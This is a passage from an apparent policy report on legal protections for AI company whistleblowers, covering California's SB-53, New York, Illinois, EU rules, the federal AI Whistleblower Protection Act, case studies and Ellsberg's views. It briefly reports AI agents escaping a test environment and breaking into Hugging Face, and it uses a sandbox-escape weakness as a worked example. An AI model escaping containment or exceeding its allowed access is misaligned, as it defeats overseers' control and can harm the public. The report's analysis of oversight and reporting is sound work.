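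Evaluators are also limited because they mostly look for what they have agreed to look for, while employees come across problems by accident. A researcher might hear in a meeting that managers intend to release a model before its tests are finished, or to say nothing about a break-in. An evaluator who has agreed only to test the model's behaviour might never learn of either plan. Evaluators also could not have reported the German case promptly if OpenAI itself had failed to notice it.

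So evaluators are most likely to replace leaks about test results and incidents a company has already found. They are a weaker substitute when the danger is a decision by the company's leaders, and they don't help staff at companies that haven't let them in. An evaluator who believed that a redaction hid a serious danger would also face much the same choice as an employee, between keeping a promise of confidentiality and telling the public without permission.

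## Which laws now protect AI employees who report danger?

No general US law stops a private employer from dismissing someone who warns of a danger to the public. Most Americans work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that no statute or contract forbids. An AI employee who wants protection has to find a statute that covers their report, and most of the statutes that might apply were written for other fields.

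Securities law protects people who report that a company has misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers staff of publicly traded companies, including those who tell only a supervisor. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An AI company employee could use these laws if the company told investors that a model had passed its safety tests when it had failed them. The laws don't protect an employee who reports a dangerous model if the company has been honest with investors about it. Workplace safety law protects complaints about hazards to staff, but not about hazards to the public.

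The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade secret lawsuits if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This matters at AI companies, where the evidence of a danger may be a test result or a training method that is also a trade secret. But the protection doesn't prevent dismissal, doesn't cover disclosures to journalists and applies only if the person suspects lawbreaking.

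State employment law fills some of the gap. California's whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids retaliation against employees in any industry who report a suspected breach of the law to a supervisor or a government agency. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. The section also does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

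### What SB-53 added

California's SB-53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so an employee may not know whether the law covers their employer.

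The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 already protected any employee who reports a breach of a legal duty, so every employee can now report a broken safety promise or a false public statement to the government with legal protection. LawAI notes that employees had never before been protected for correcting what a company says about its safety framework.

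SB-53 also protects reports of danger when the company has broken no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee". This is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as a death that follows a loss of control over a model. It is unclear how many people qualify. On LawAI's broad reading, anyone who works on information security might, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, while on a narrow reading only part of the safety team would. A court may have to decide, and until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report a danger.

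The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB-53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

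These conditions exclude cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however much damage they might do, and hundreds of deaths that happen in separate incidents. They also exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, so the definition doesn't help an engineer who fears what the armed forces will do with a model. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, since nobody can estimate with much confidence how many people a new kind of accident would kill.

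Bullock and Arnold imagined a company that releases a model that can plan cyberattacks and misdescribes its tests. In their example, the attacks would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. That damage is far below $1 billion, so a covered employee would have to argue that the loss of power or water could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Any employee could report the false statement about the tests, but only if it concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own framework. The employee had no clear remedy in 2025 but would have a reasonable, though uncertain, case today.

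### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report a danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. This list does not include journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must send that office their reports of critical safety incidents. An employee can report a breach of the law to any government agency, but one who reports only a danger should choose the Attorney General.

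Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation and any actions taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding anyone accused in the report. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, but a company could meet these requirements without changing anything in response to a report.

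LawAI found that SB-53 lets employees use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB-53 if they were identified and fired.

SB-53 also bars companies from using contracts or policies to prevent these disclosures, so OpenAI could not use its 2024 exit agreement to stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. But the ban doesn't cover agreements not to criticise a company in public, and the law's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees.

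### What happens after retaliation

The rules on proof are the strongest part of the law and closely resemble those for nuclear power workers. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation before the case ends, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, and an employee who wins can recover legal costs. Early orders are useful in the AI industry because a safety researcher who wins their job back three years later may return to a company that has already released several new models.

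Breaking SB-53's disclosure rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but the labour authorities can fine it only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. A retaliation lawsuit could cost the company far more, particularly if the employee lost equity.

### The case for a narrow law

The bill was broader for most of its time in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September, lists the changes that legislators made to meet objections. They removed contractors from the whistleblower section, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The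 analysis notes that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were only a week old.

Critics thought the law protected whistleblowers less than it appeared to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objected that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticized the law. The loss of contractors is probably the most serious of these changes, because a contractor who spends months testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon may know more about that danger than most of the company's own staff.

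There are decent arguments for protecting only covered employees. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for preventing critical incidents are likely to be the best judges of them, so limiting danger reports to these employees should produce better-informed reports. Bullock and Arnold's worry about staff passing technical secrets to competitors applies more strongly to a large, changing group of contractors, though the law could have addressed it by restricting whom contractors may tell. A broader bill might also have been vetoed, as Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the more ambitious SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic supported SB-53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it even after the cuts.

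The numerical threshold is harder to defend. Excluding a danger to 40 people from the law does not make a company's trade secrets any safer, since a report to the Attorney General stays confidential whatever the size of the danger.

### What the first year has shown

There is little public evidence of how well the protections work. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Employees might have sent many warnings during 2026 or none.

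The law's visible effects are in the reporting policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published around the time it took effect. California was still settling larger questions in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing the law. The guide treats basic matters as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

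It is also uncertain what officials would do with a good report. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in if a company has broken no law, and that the emergency services office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General can pass a report on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more power, since it can shut down a reactor.

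OpenAI's disputed dismissals of 2026 show gaps in the law's protection. The safety executive who lost her job in January had objected to a product's risk to children, which is serious but not a "catastrophic risk" as SB-53 defines it. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, which the law does not protect. If any of the three researchers could show that a protected report to a manager contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its own explanation in court, using evidence it has so far kept private.

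### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, contains no whistleblower provisions. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers, and the amended version she signed in March 2026 removed it. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators had already cut the protections in an earlier amendment.

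This matters less than it sounds, because New York's general employment law is broader than California's. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, the law protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity.

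New York normally requires employees to try to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body, a term that includes Congress and state legislators. They can skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would hide the evidence or already knows and will do nothing. An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can get their job back, along with lost pay and sometimes punitive damages. New York does not ease the employee's burden of proof as California does, and a court can make the employee pay the employer's legal costs if the case had no basis.

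Illinois has both a general whistleblower law and one specific to AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the AI law on 6 July 2026, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's, including the definition of a covered employee and the catastrophic threshold. It improves on California's by letting covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency as well as the Attorney General. It also requires an anonymous channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB-53 already requires all of this, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the channel as a step beyond California.

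The Illinois act leaves out California's rules on proof, legal costs and temporary court orders, and gives individuals no right to sue over violations. A covered employee who suffers retaliation would therefore do better to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, that law has protected any employee who tells a supervisor, a board member or a government agency about what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger. The employee doesn't have to work on safety or estimate how many people might die.

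The AI act also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against an employee who, in good faith, discloses a violation of the AI act. Unlike the Whistleblower Act's rules on reporting dangers, the new sentence does not limit who may receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper that a company had ignored its own safety framework, though a court might well read it more narrowly. The duty to have a framework does not begin in Illinois until 2028.

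California, New York and Illinois have similar rules on what AI companies must publish, but they differ in how they protect employees. An employee in New York or Illinois can report a danger on easier terms than one in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, though a law aimed at AI rules might not affect general employment laws.

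### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum rules that each member state must write into national law. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI regrets that SB-53 does not cover relatives, since couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

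Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give a substantive reply within three months. Employees may also go straight to the authorities. If an employer punishes someone who reported, the court presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer has to prove otherwise. Contracts cannot waive these rights, and a person is not liable for disclosing a trade secret if doing so was necessary to reveal a breach.

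The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. But the AI Act's protection for whistleblowers, in Article 87, did not apply until 2 August 2026, so for eight months the AI Office invited reports without being able to offer that protection. An OpenAI employee in Dublin who had reported the Hugging Face break-in on the day it became public, about two weeks before Article 87 applied, would have had to rely on the directive's coverage of older EU rules, such as those on data protection.

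In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to sixteen months. The proposal did not change the August 2026 start date for whistleblower protections.

The directive protects reports of danger only when the danger involves a breach of EU law. However, a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and employees need only reasonably suspect that a breach is likely. The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so many serious dangers would at least arguably involve a breach. Some countries go further. Irish law protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, and French law protects reports of a threat to the public interest. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is outside the EU but has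 a rule much like Ireland's.

### One engineer and three conversations

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company believes that the company's agents could reach the internet through a weakness in the closed system used to test them. The fear is realistic, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. The company has broken no law, and its published safety framework does not cover this kind of weakness. The engineer tells a manager, then an official, and finally a journalist. The table shows whether each law would protect the engineer. The Illinois row describes the state's general Whistleblower Act.

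| Law | Manager | Official | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No | No | No |
| California, most employees | No | No | No |
| California, covered employee | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes, on the same condition, if the official works for the Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
| New York | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No |
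| Illinois | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| EU minimum rules | Only if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach | Only if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach | Only with such a suspicion, and after official reports have failed or in an emergency |
| Ireland | Yes, if someone's health or safety is at risk | Yes, through the official channels | Only after official reports have failed or in an emergency |

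In California, whether the law protects the engineer who reports the weakness to a manager depends first on their job. An engineer who maintains the test system is probably a covered employee, because preventing a loss of control is part of the work, but one from another team who notices the same weakness probably is not. The covered engineer must also have good reason to think that an escape could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The July incident makes an escape easier to foresee, but it caused no known damage near that scale. In New York, the same engineer would only need to describe the weakness and explain who might get hurt.

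Reporting to the official is riskier if the engineer brings documents. The federal trade secret exception requires a suspected breach of the law, and this engineer doesn't suspect one. The company might sue over copied test records even where state law forbids it to fire the engineer. A court could treat that lawsuit as retaliation, but the engineer would have to persuade it. It would be safer to describe the problem and let the official ask the company for the records. In New York, the engineer has already met the requirement to tell a supervisor, provided the company has had a fair chance to respond.

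None of the American laws protects the conversation with the journalist. The company could dismiss the engineer for it, and could sue if the engineer revealed confidential information. In the EU, an engineer who suspected a breach could go public if the authorities had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. The engineer could go public at once if they reasonably believed that the danger to the public was imminent or obvious. An AI agent about to escape its test system might be such a danger.

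The earlier reports to the manager and the Attorney General could still help a covered engineer in California who was dismissed after the article appeared. The company would say it dismissed the engineer because of the article. But if the engineer showed that the reports had contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer for the article alone.

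## What would the bills before the US Congress add?

Federal law does not currently protect an engineer who warns that AI agents could escape from a test system if the company has broken no law. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would probably protect an engineer who told a manager or an official, but not one who told a journalist. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. He and one of the Democrats, Brian Schatz, had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024.

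### What an employee could report

The bill would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which is any security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. William Saunders described such a lapse when he told the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken GPT-4. An employee who reported a lapse would not have to show that it was illegal or that anyone had tried to exploit it.

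It also protects reports of an "AI violation", which includes a breach of any federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The signers of the 2024 letter on a right to warn found this second protection missing from ordinary whistleblower law. Unlike California's law, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths.

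Federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A report that a model due for release next week had failed a safety test would be strong on all three factors. A forecast that AI might escape human control within several years would be weak on timing, and perhaps on likelihood, however well informed the forecaster was.

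Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, describe it as protecting anyone who discloses a substantial and specific danger. The bill's text is slightly narrower because it refers to a failure to respond to the danger. If an engineer notices a weakness and tells a manager the same afternoon, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so its lawyers could argue that the bill does not cover the report. A court might well reject that argument, since it would give the least protection to the employees who report soonest, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a few words.

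### Who could report, and to whom

S. 1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so it would protect many people whom California's law leaves out. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version of the federal bill added contractors, but the original text already included them.

These people could report to a supervisor, or to anyone else at the company who they reasonably believe has the power to investigate or fix the problem. They could also report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, and testify in an official investigation.

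The bill would have helped some people who have clashed with OpenAI more than others. Saunders' Senate testimony would clearly have qualified. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 could have argued that a risk to children was a substantial and specific danger to public health. She could not argue this under California's catastrophic threshold. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo fits the definition of a vulnerability, but he sent it to board members, and it is debatable whether a director counts as someone "working for the employer". OpenAI says it fired him for leaking, and the bill would not have protected him for sharing a document with three outside researchers. It also would not cover the contacts with outside safety organisations that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni say OpenAI objected to, because METR and similar groups are not public authorities.

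The bill protects only a "lawful act", so an employee could lose its protection by breaking into a colleague's files to collect evidence or by passing classified information to someone without clearance.

### From complaint to remedy

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill uses the procedure from the whistleblower law for airline workers, which divides the burden of proof the same way as the law for nuclear power workers. Under the airline law, the department can order the company to reinstate the employee while the company contests the decision.

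If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Nuclear power workers have to wait a year before they can sue. An employee who won would get their job back with the seniority they would have had, double the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs.

Under the bill, an employee can sue only after complaining to the department, and the airline law allows just 90 days for that complaint. A researcher who spent four months looking for another job before calling a lawyer might already have lost the chance to sue, even though the bill allows a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learned the important facts.

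Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the employee into arbitration first. OpenAI's 2024 exit contract included both kinds of terms, but they could not have blocked a retaliation claim under the bill. A promise not to criticise the company in public would still have been valid, because the bill does not protect public criticism.

### Stuck in committee

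The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, according to U.S. Senate records. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action when it was updated in June 2026. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley.

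In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists amendments from the pair among more than 500 that senators submitted that day. The Senate ordered them to "lie on the table", which means that a senator may still call them up later.

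The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). As of mid-October, the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). By early December there was no public sign that senators had voted on the whistleblower amendment. The amendment could still get into the law, because the two chambers have to agree on a final text and their negotiators often add provisions at that stage.

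### Other proposals in Congress

A broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also includes whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Its section on retaliation has the same heading as the main section of Grassley's bill, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's version stronger.

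One advantage of the House draft is that it puts the whistleblower section alongside new rules on transparency and independent audits for frontier developers, so employees could check their company's conduct against specific duties. Grassley's bill creates no safety duties. It calls a failure to respond to danger a "violation", but it doesn't forbid that failure or punish a company for it.

Three other proposals could add an official with the power to act on a report, which Grassley's bill lacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An employee could then raise a concern with an official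 on site, and Grassley's bill would protect that conversation because the official would work for a regulator.

New safety rules would also make reports easier to defend. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for language on containing AI systems in the act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If federal law required companies to contain their agents, an engineer could report a breach without showing how substantial the danger was. But the revised FRONTIER Act that Transformer describes sets no binding safety standards.

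### Thirty people who came forward

Members of Congress have little evidence from AI companies about whether such laws would work. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at other industries instead. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Intelligence was the most common, with three cases from the National Security Agency alone, and energy came second.

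They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 items of information from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the evidence was incomplete, they give a range from the figure if none of the unclear cases had the feature to the figure if all of them did.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| A grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
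| A financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of these people first raised their concerns inside their organisation, and most of them later gave up on that route. A law that protected only reports to officials would not have protected their first reports, so it matters that Grassley's bill covers internal reports too. But all four people who sought anonymity had gone to journalists or to WikiLeaks, the site that publishes leaked documents, and the bill does not cover disclosures to either.

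Beri and Baker also looked for what had discouraged people from reporting. Fear of retaliation was present in 43–83% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in 40–83%. The ranges are wide because the sources often did not mention such worries. Even so, many people seem to doubt that a report will achieve anything, and a ban on retaliation would not address that doubt.

Beri and Baker acknowledge a serious limitation of their sample, which includes only people who spoke up and succeeded. If more than half suffered retaliation and spoke anyway, the employees most afraid of retaliation may be missing from the sample. The study therefore can't show how many more people would report if the law protected them. Beri and Baker did collect information on colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

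They also chose from famous cases, and a dramatic dismissal helps to make a case famous, so the true rate of retaliation may be lower. With only 30 cases, chance alone could move the observed rate by about 18 percentage points either way. An earlier study of 26 drug industry whistleblowers gives some support to the finding on motives. All of them stood to gain money from their lawsuits, but the study found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half of them reported health problems caused by stress.

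### Paying for information

Grassley's bill would compensate people who suffered retaliation, but it would not reward people whose warnings proved correct. Beri and Baker think an AI whistleblower programme should offer such rewards. Their model is the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects because of their information.

The SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, and Bullock and Arnold's figures for its payments work out at about $5 million per recipient. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. Some tips take years to produce a penalty, so these figures don't give the exact odds of receiving an award, but the odds are clearly long. Critics also say that the office is badly understaffed, with only 30 to 50 people to sort through the tips.

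Only four of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample used a legal process that could have paid them, and only two of those succeeded. The low share with a financial motive may therefore just mean that hardly anyone could expect a reward. The experiments Beri and Baker cite found that rewards make people more likely to report. The evidence is mixed on whether money weakens the moral motive that nearly everyone in the sample seems to have had.

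A reward set as a percentage of a fine is also large only if the fine is large. At the SEC's top rate, SB-53's maximum fine of $1 million would produce a reward of $300,000, about a sixth of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. Beri and Baker suggest higher percentages for AI unless the fines are big enough, because whistleblowers may give up very well-paid careers. They would keep every reward below the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, collect the reward and share the profit.

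They also warn that companies could use a very generous reward scheme as a reason to resist audits, so Congress might do better to start small. That seems sensible. Congress would first have to pass some AI safety rules with fines for breaking them.

### Objections to the bill

A company could reasonably complain that it would not know what the bill requires. Nobody can say exactly what it means to respond "appropriately" to a danger from a technology this new, and two competent researchers may disagree about whether a model needs another month of testing. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Their answer clarifies what counts as a danger better than what counts as an appropriate response. However, the company only has to leave the employee alone,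 even if it believes the employee is wrong. It doesn't have to prove that its response was appropriate.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem. The bill would let an employee take information to any of the 535 members of Congress, and it does not require members to keep it confidential. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting to put them on the public record, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution. A member could do the same with a company's training methods. But an employee can usually describe a danger without handing over technical details, and regulators routinely handle business secrets. Congress could still limit the risk by naming committees to receive technical material, as it did for intelligence staff in 1998.

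Some employees would also abuse the law. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety report and then call the firing retaliation. The bill requires a reasonable belief, and a company with good records of the poor work should be able to win, but it would still have to pay for its defence. The airline law lets the department award an employer up to $1,000 in legal fees for a complaint made in bad faith, which would cover perhaps two hours of a lawyer's time. However, a report made from a bad motive can still be true. At least a third of the people in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had a grudge, and they had all exposed real wrongdoing.

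The bill has no exemption for small firms. It applies to anyone engaged in commerce who pays people for work, and its definition of artificial intelligence covers most software that learns from data, apart from common products such as word processors. A shop with ten employees that uses an AI system to screen job applicants could face a complaint under a law written with OpenAI in mind. The law would cost the shop nothing in a year without complaints, because it does not require the shop to run a hotline, file reports or hire an auditor. California avoided the problem by applying its law only to developers of the largest models.

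### What supporters still want

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but think it helps people too late. A researcher deciding whether to call a senator may not know that the company's non-disclosure agreement cannot legally prevent the call. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that found broad agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. The SEC can penalise a company just for imposing such an agreement on its staff. Grassley's bill would make the agreement unenforceable against a protected report but would still let the company write it. This omission is strange because *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons' office, gives the chilling effect of these agreements as a reason for the bill.

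The bill also covers only people a company pays. Many outside researchers test AI models without pay, and a company can close their accounts if it dislikes what they find. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to protect these researchers, and point out that the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. Outsiders sometimes uncover what insiders miss or hide. Harry Markopolos, who is in Beri and Baker's sample, reported Bernard Madoff's fraud without ever having worked for him. But a company also needs to be able to cut off people who misuse its models. Some of those people would claim to be researchers, and a court would have to decide whether they were.

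Sayidali and colleagues' remaining concern is equity. The bill forbids discrimination in the "terms and conditions of employment or post-employment", but a court might not read this to cover cancelling a former employee's shares or shutting them out of a sale. Even if it did, the court could refuse to put a price on shares in a private company. Double back pay would then leave out most of what someone like Kokotajlo stood to lose. They think one sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation would remove the doubt about coverage. Valuing the shares should also be manageable if the company has let its staff sell to outside buyers, since those sales show what buyers will pay.

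## Does the case for leaking nuclear secrets carry over to AI companies?

American law rarely protects an employee who gives secret documents to a journalist. Daniel Ellsberg thought insiders should sometimes do it anyway. He wrote mostly about governments but applied the argument to companies too. In his essay *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, first published in 2010, he praises Merrell Williams, a paralegal who copied 4,000 pages of a tobacco company's papers. The papers showed that the company had long known how harmful and addictive cigarettes were.

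Ellsberg said much less about AI. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said humanity was unlikely to survive a list of dangers that included AI. But in *Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*, his son Michael told the podcast host Shapira that his father had no opinion on whether AI would destroy humanity.

### Why insiders keep dangerous secrets

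Ellsberg accepted that officials stay silent mostly because they fear for their careers, since those who leak can lose their clearance, job and pension. But he thought loyalty mattered too. A group tests whether people deserve to know its secrets and offers access as an honour, so revealing the secrets feels like betraying the group. New members also have to promise silence before they know what the secrets are. In *Daniel Ellsberg*, an Index on Censorship interview he gave at 90, he advised young people to have their "fingers crossed" when they make such a promise.

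A promise to keep a secret can also commit a person to lying. Tony Russo, a close friend at RAND, asked Ellsberg several times whether he knew anyone with access to the study that became the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg said no, although he had the study in his safe. Russo later helped him copy it.

Leakers also lose friends. For at least fifteen years after Ellsberg's trial, all but two or three of his former colleagues avoided being in a room with him, because contact could endanger their own clearances. AI staff probably have less to fear, since they can often find work at a competitor or a non-profit. William Saunders, for example, joined Anthropic after criticising OpenAI in the Senate.

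Some insiders stay quiet because they hope to moderate a bad policy from within. Ellsberg thought this achieved little and was mainly the more comfortable choice. Bob Peurifoy's career at Sandia is evidence against that view, because he obeyed the secrecy rules and still got safer bombs into the stockpile. But Peurifoy could refuse to approve a new weapon, so an AI safety researcher who can only advise has less reason to expect the same result.

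### "Don't wait"

*Daniel Ellsberg's Moral Acuity Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Solomon, 2024) describes a 2014 billboard at Washington bus stops on which Ellsberg urged officials not to wait, as he had, until a war had started or thousands more people had died. He wanted them to release documents that revealed lies, crimes or "internal projections of costs and dangers". He thought documents were essential because officials would deny anything less, and most people would believe the denials.

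Ellsberg recommended that insiders stay in their jobs long enough to collect good evidence and, ideally, take it to Congress while still employed, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Daniel Ellsberg On Whistleblowing* (2018). He admitted that nobody had fully done this. He also wrote that Edward Snowden, who leaked secret surveillance programmes in 2013, had done at 30 what Ellsberg wished he had done at that age. Ellsberg was 30 in 1961, the year the Joint Chiefs told him how many people their war plan would kill.

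In Ellsberg's ideal system, leaking nuclear weapons data, intercepted communications or the names of secret agents would remain a crime. This is hard to reconcile with the same essay's call for "more Vanunus", because Mordechai Vanunu disclosed how Israel produced its nuclear weapons, and an American who did the same could go to prison under Ellsberg's rules.

Ellsberg estimated that much less than 1% of classified material more than two or three years old still needed protection. As evidence, he said the government had searched the Pentagon Papers for two years without finding a line it could show had harmed national security. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the judge dismissed the case against him before a jury could decide it, and Ellsberg had kept four volumes from the press, apparently because publishing them might disrupt peace negotiations.

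### Who should decide?

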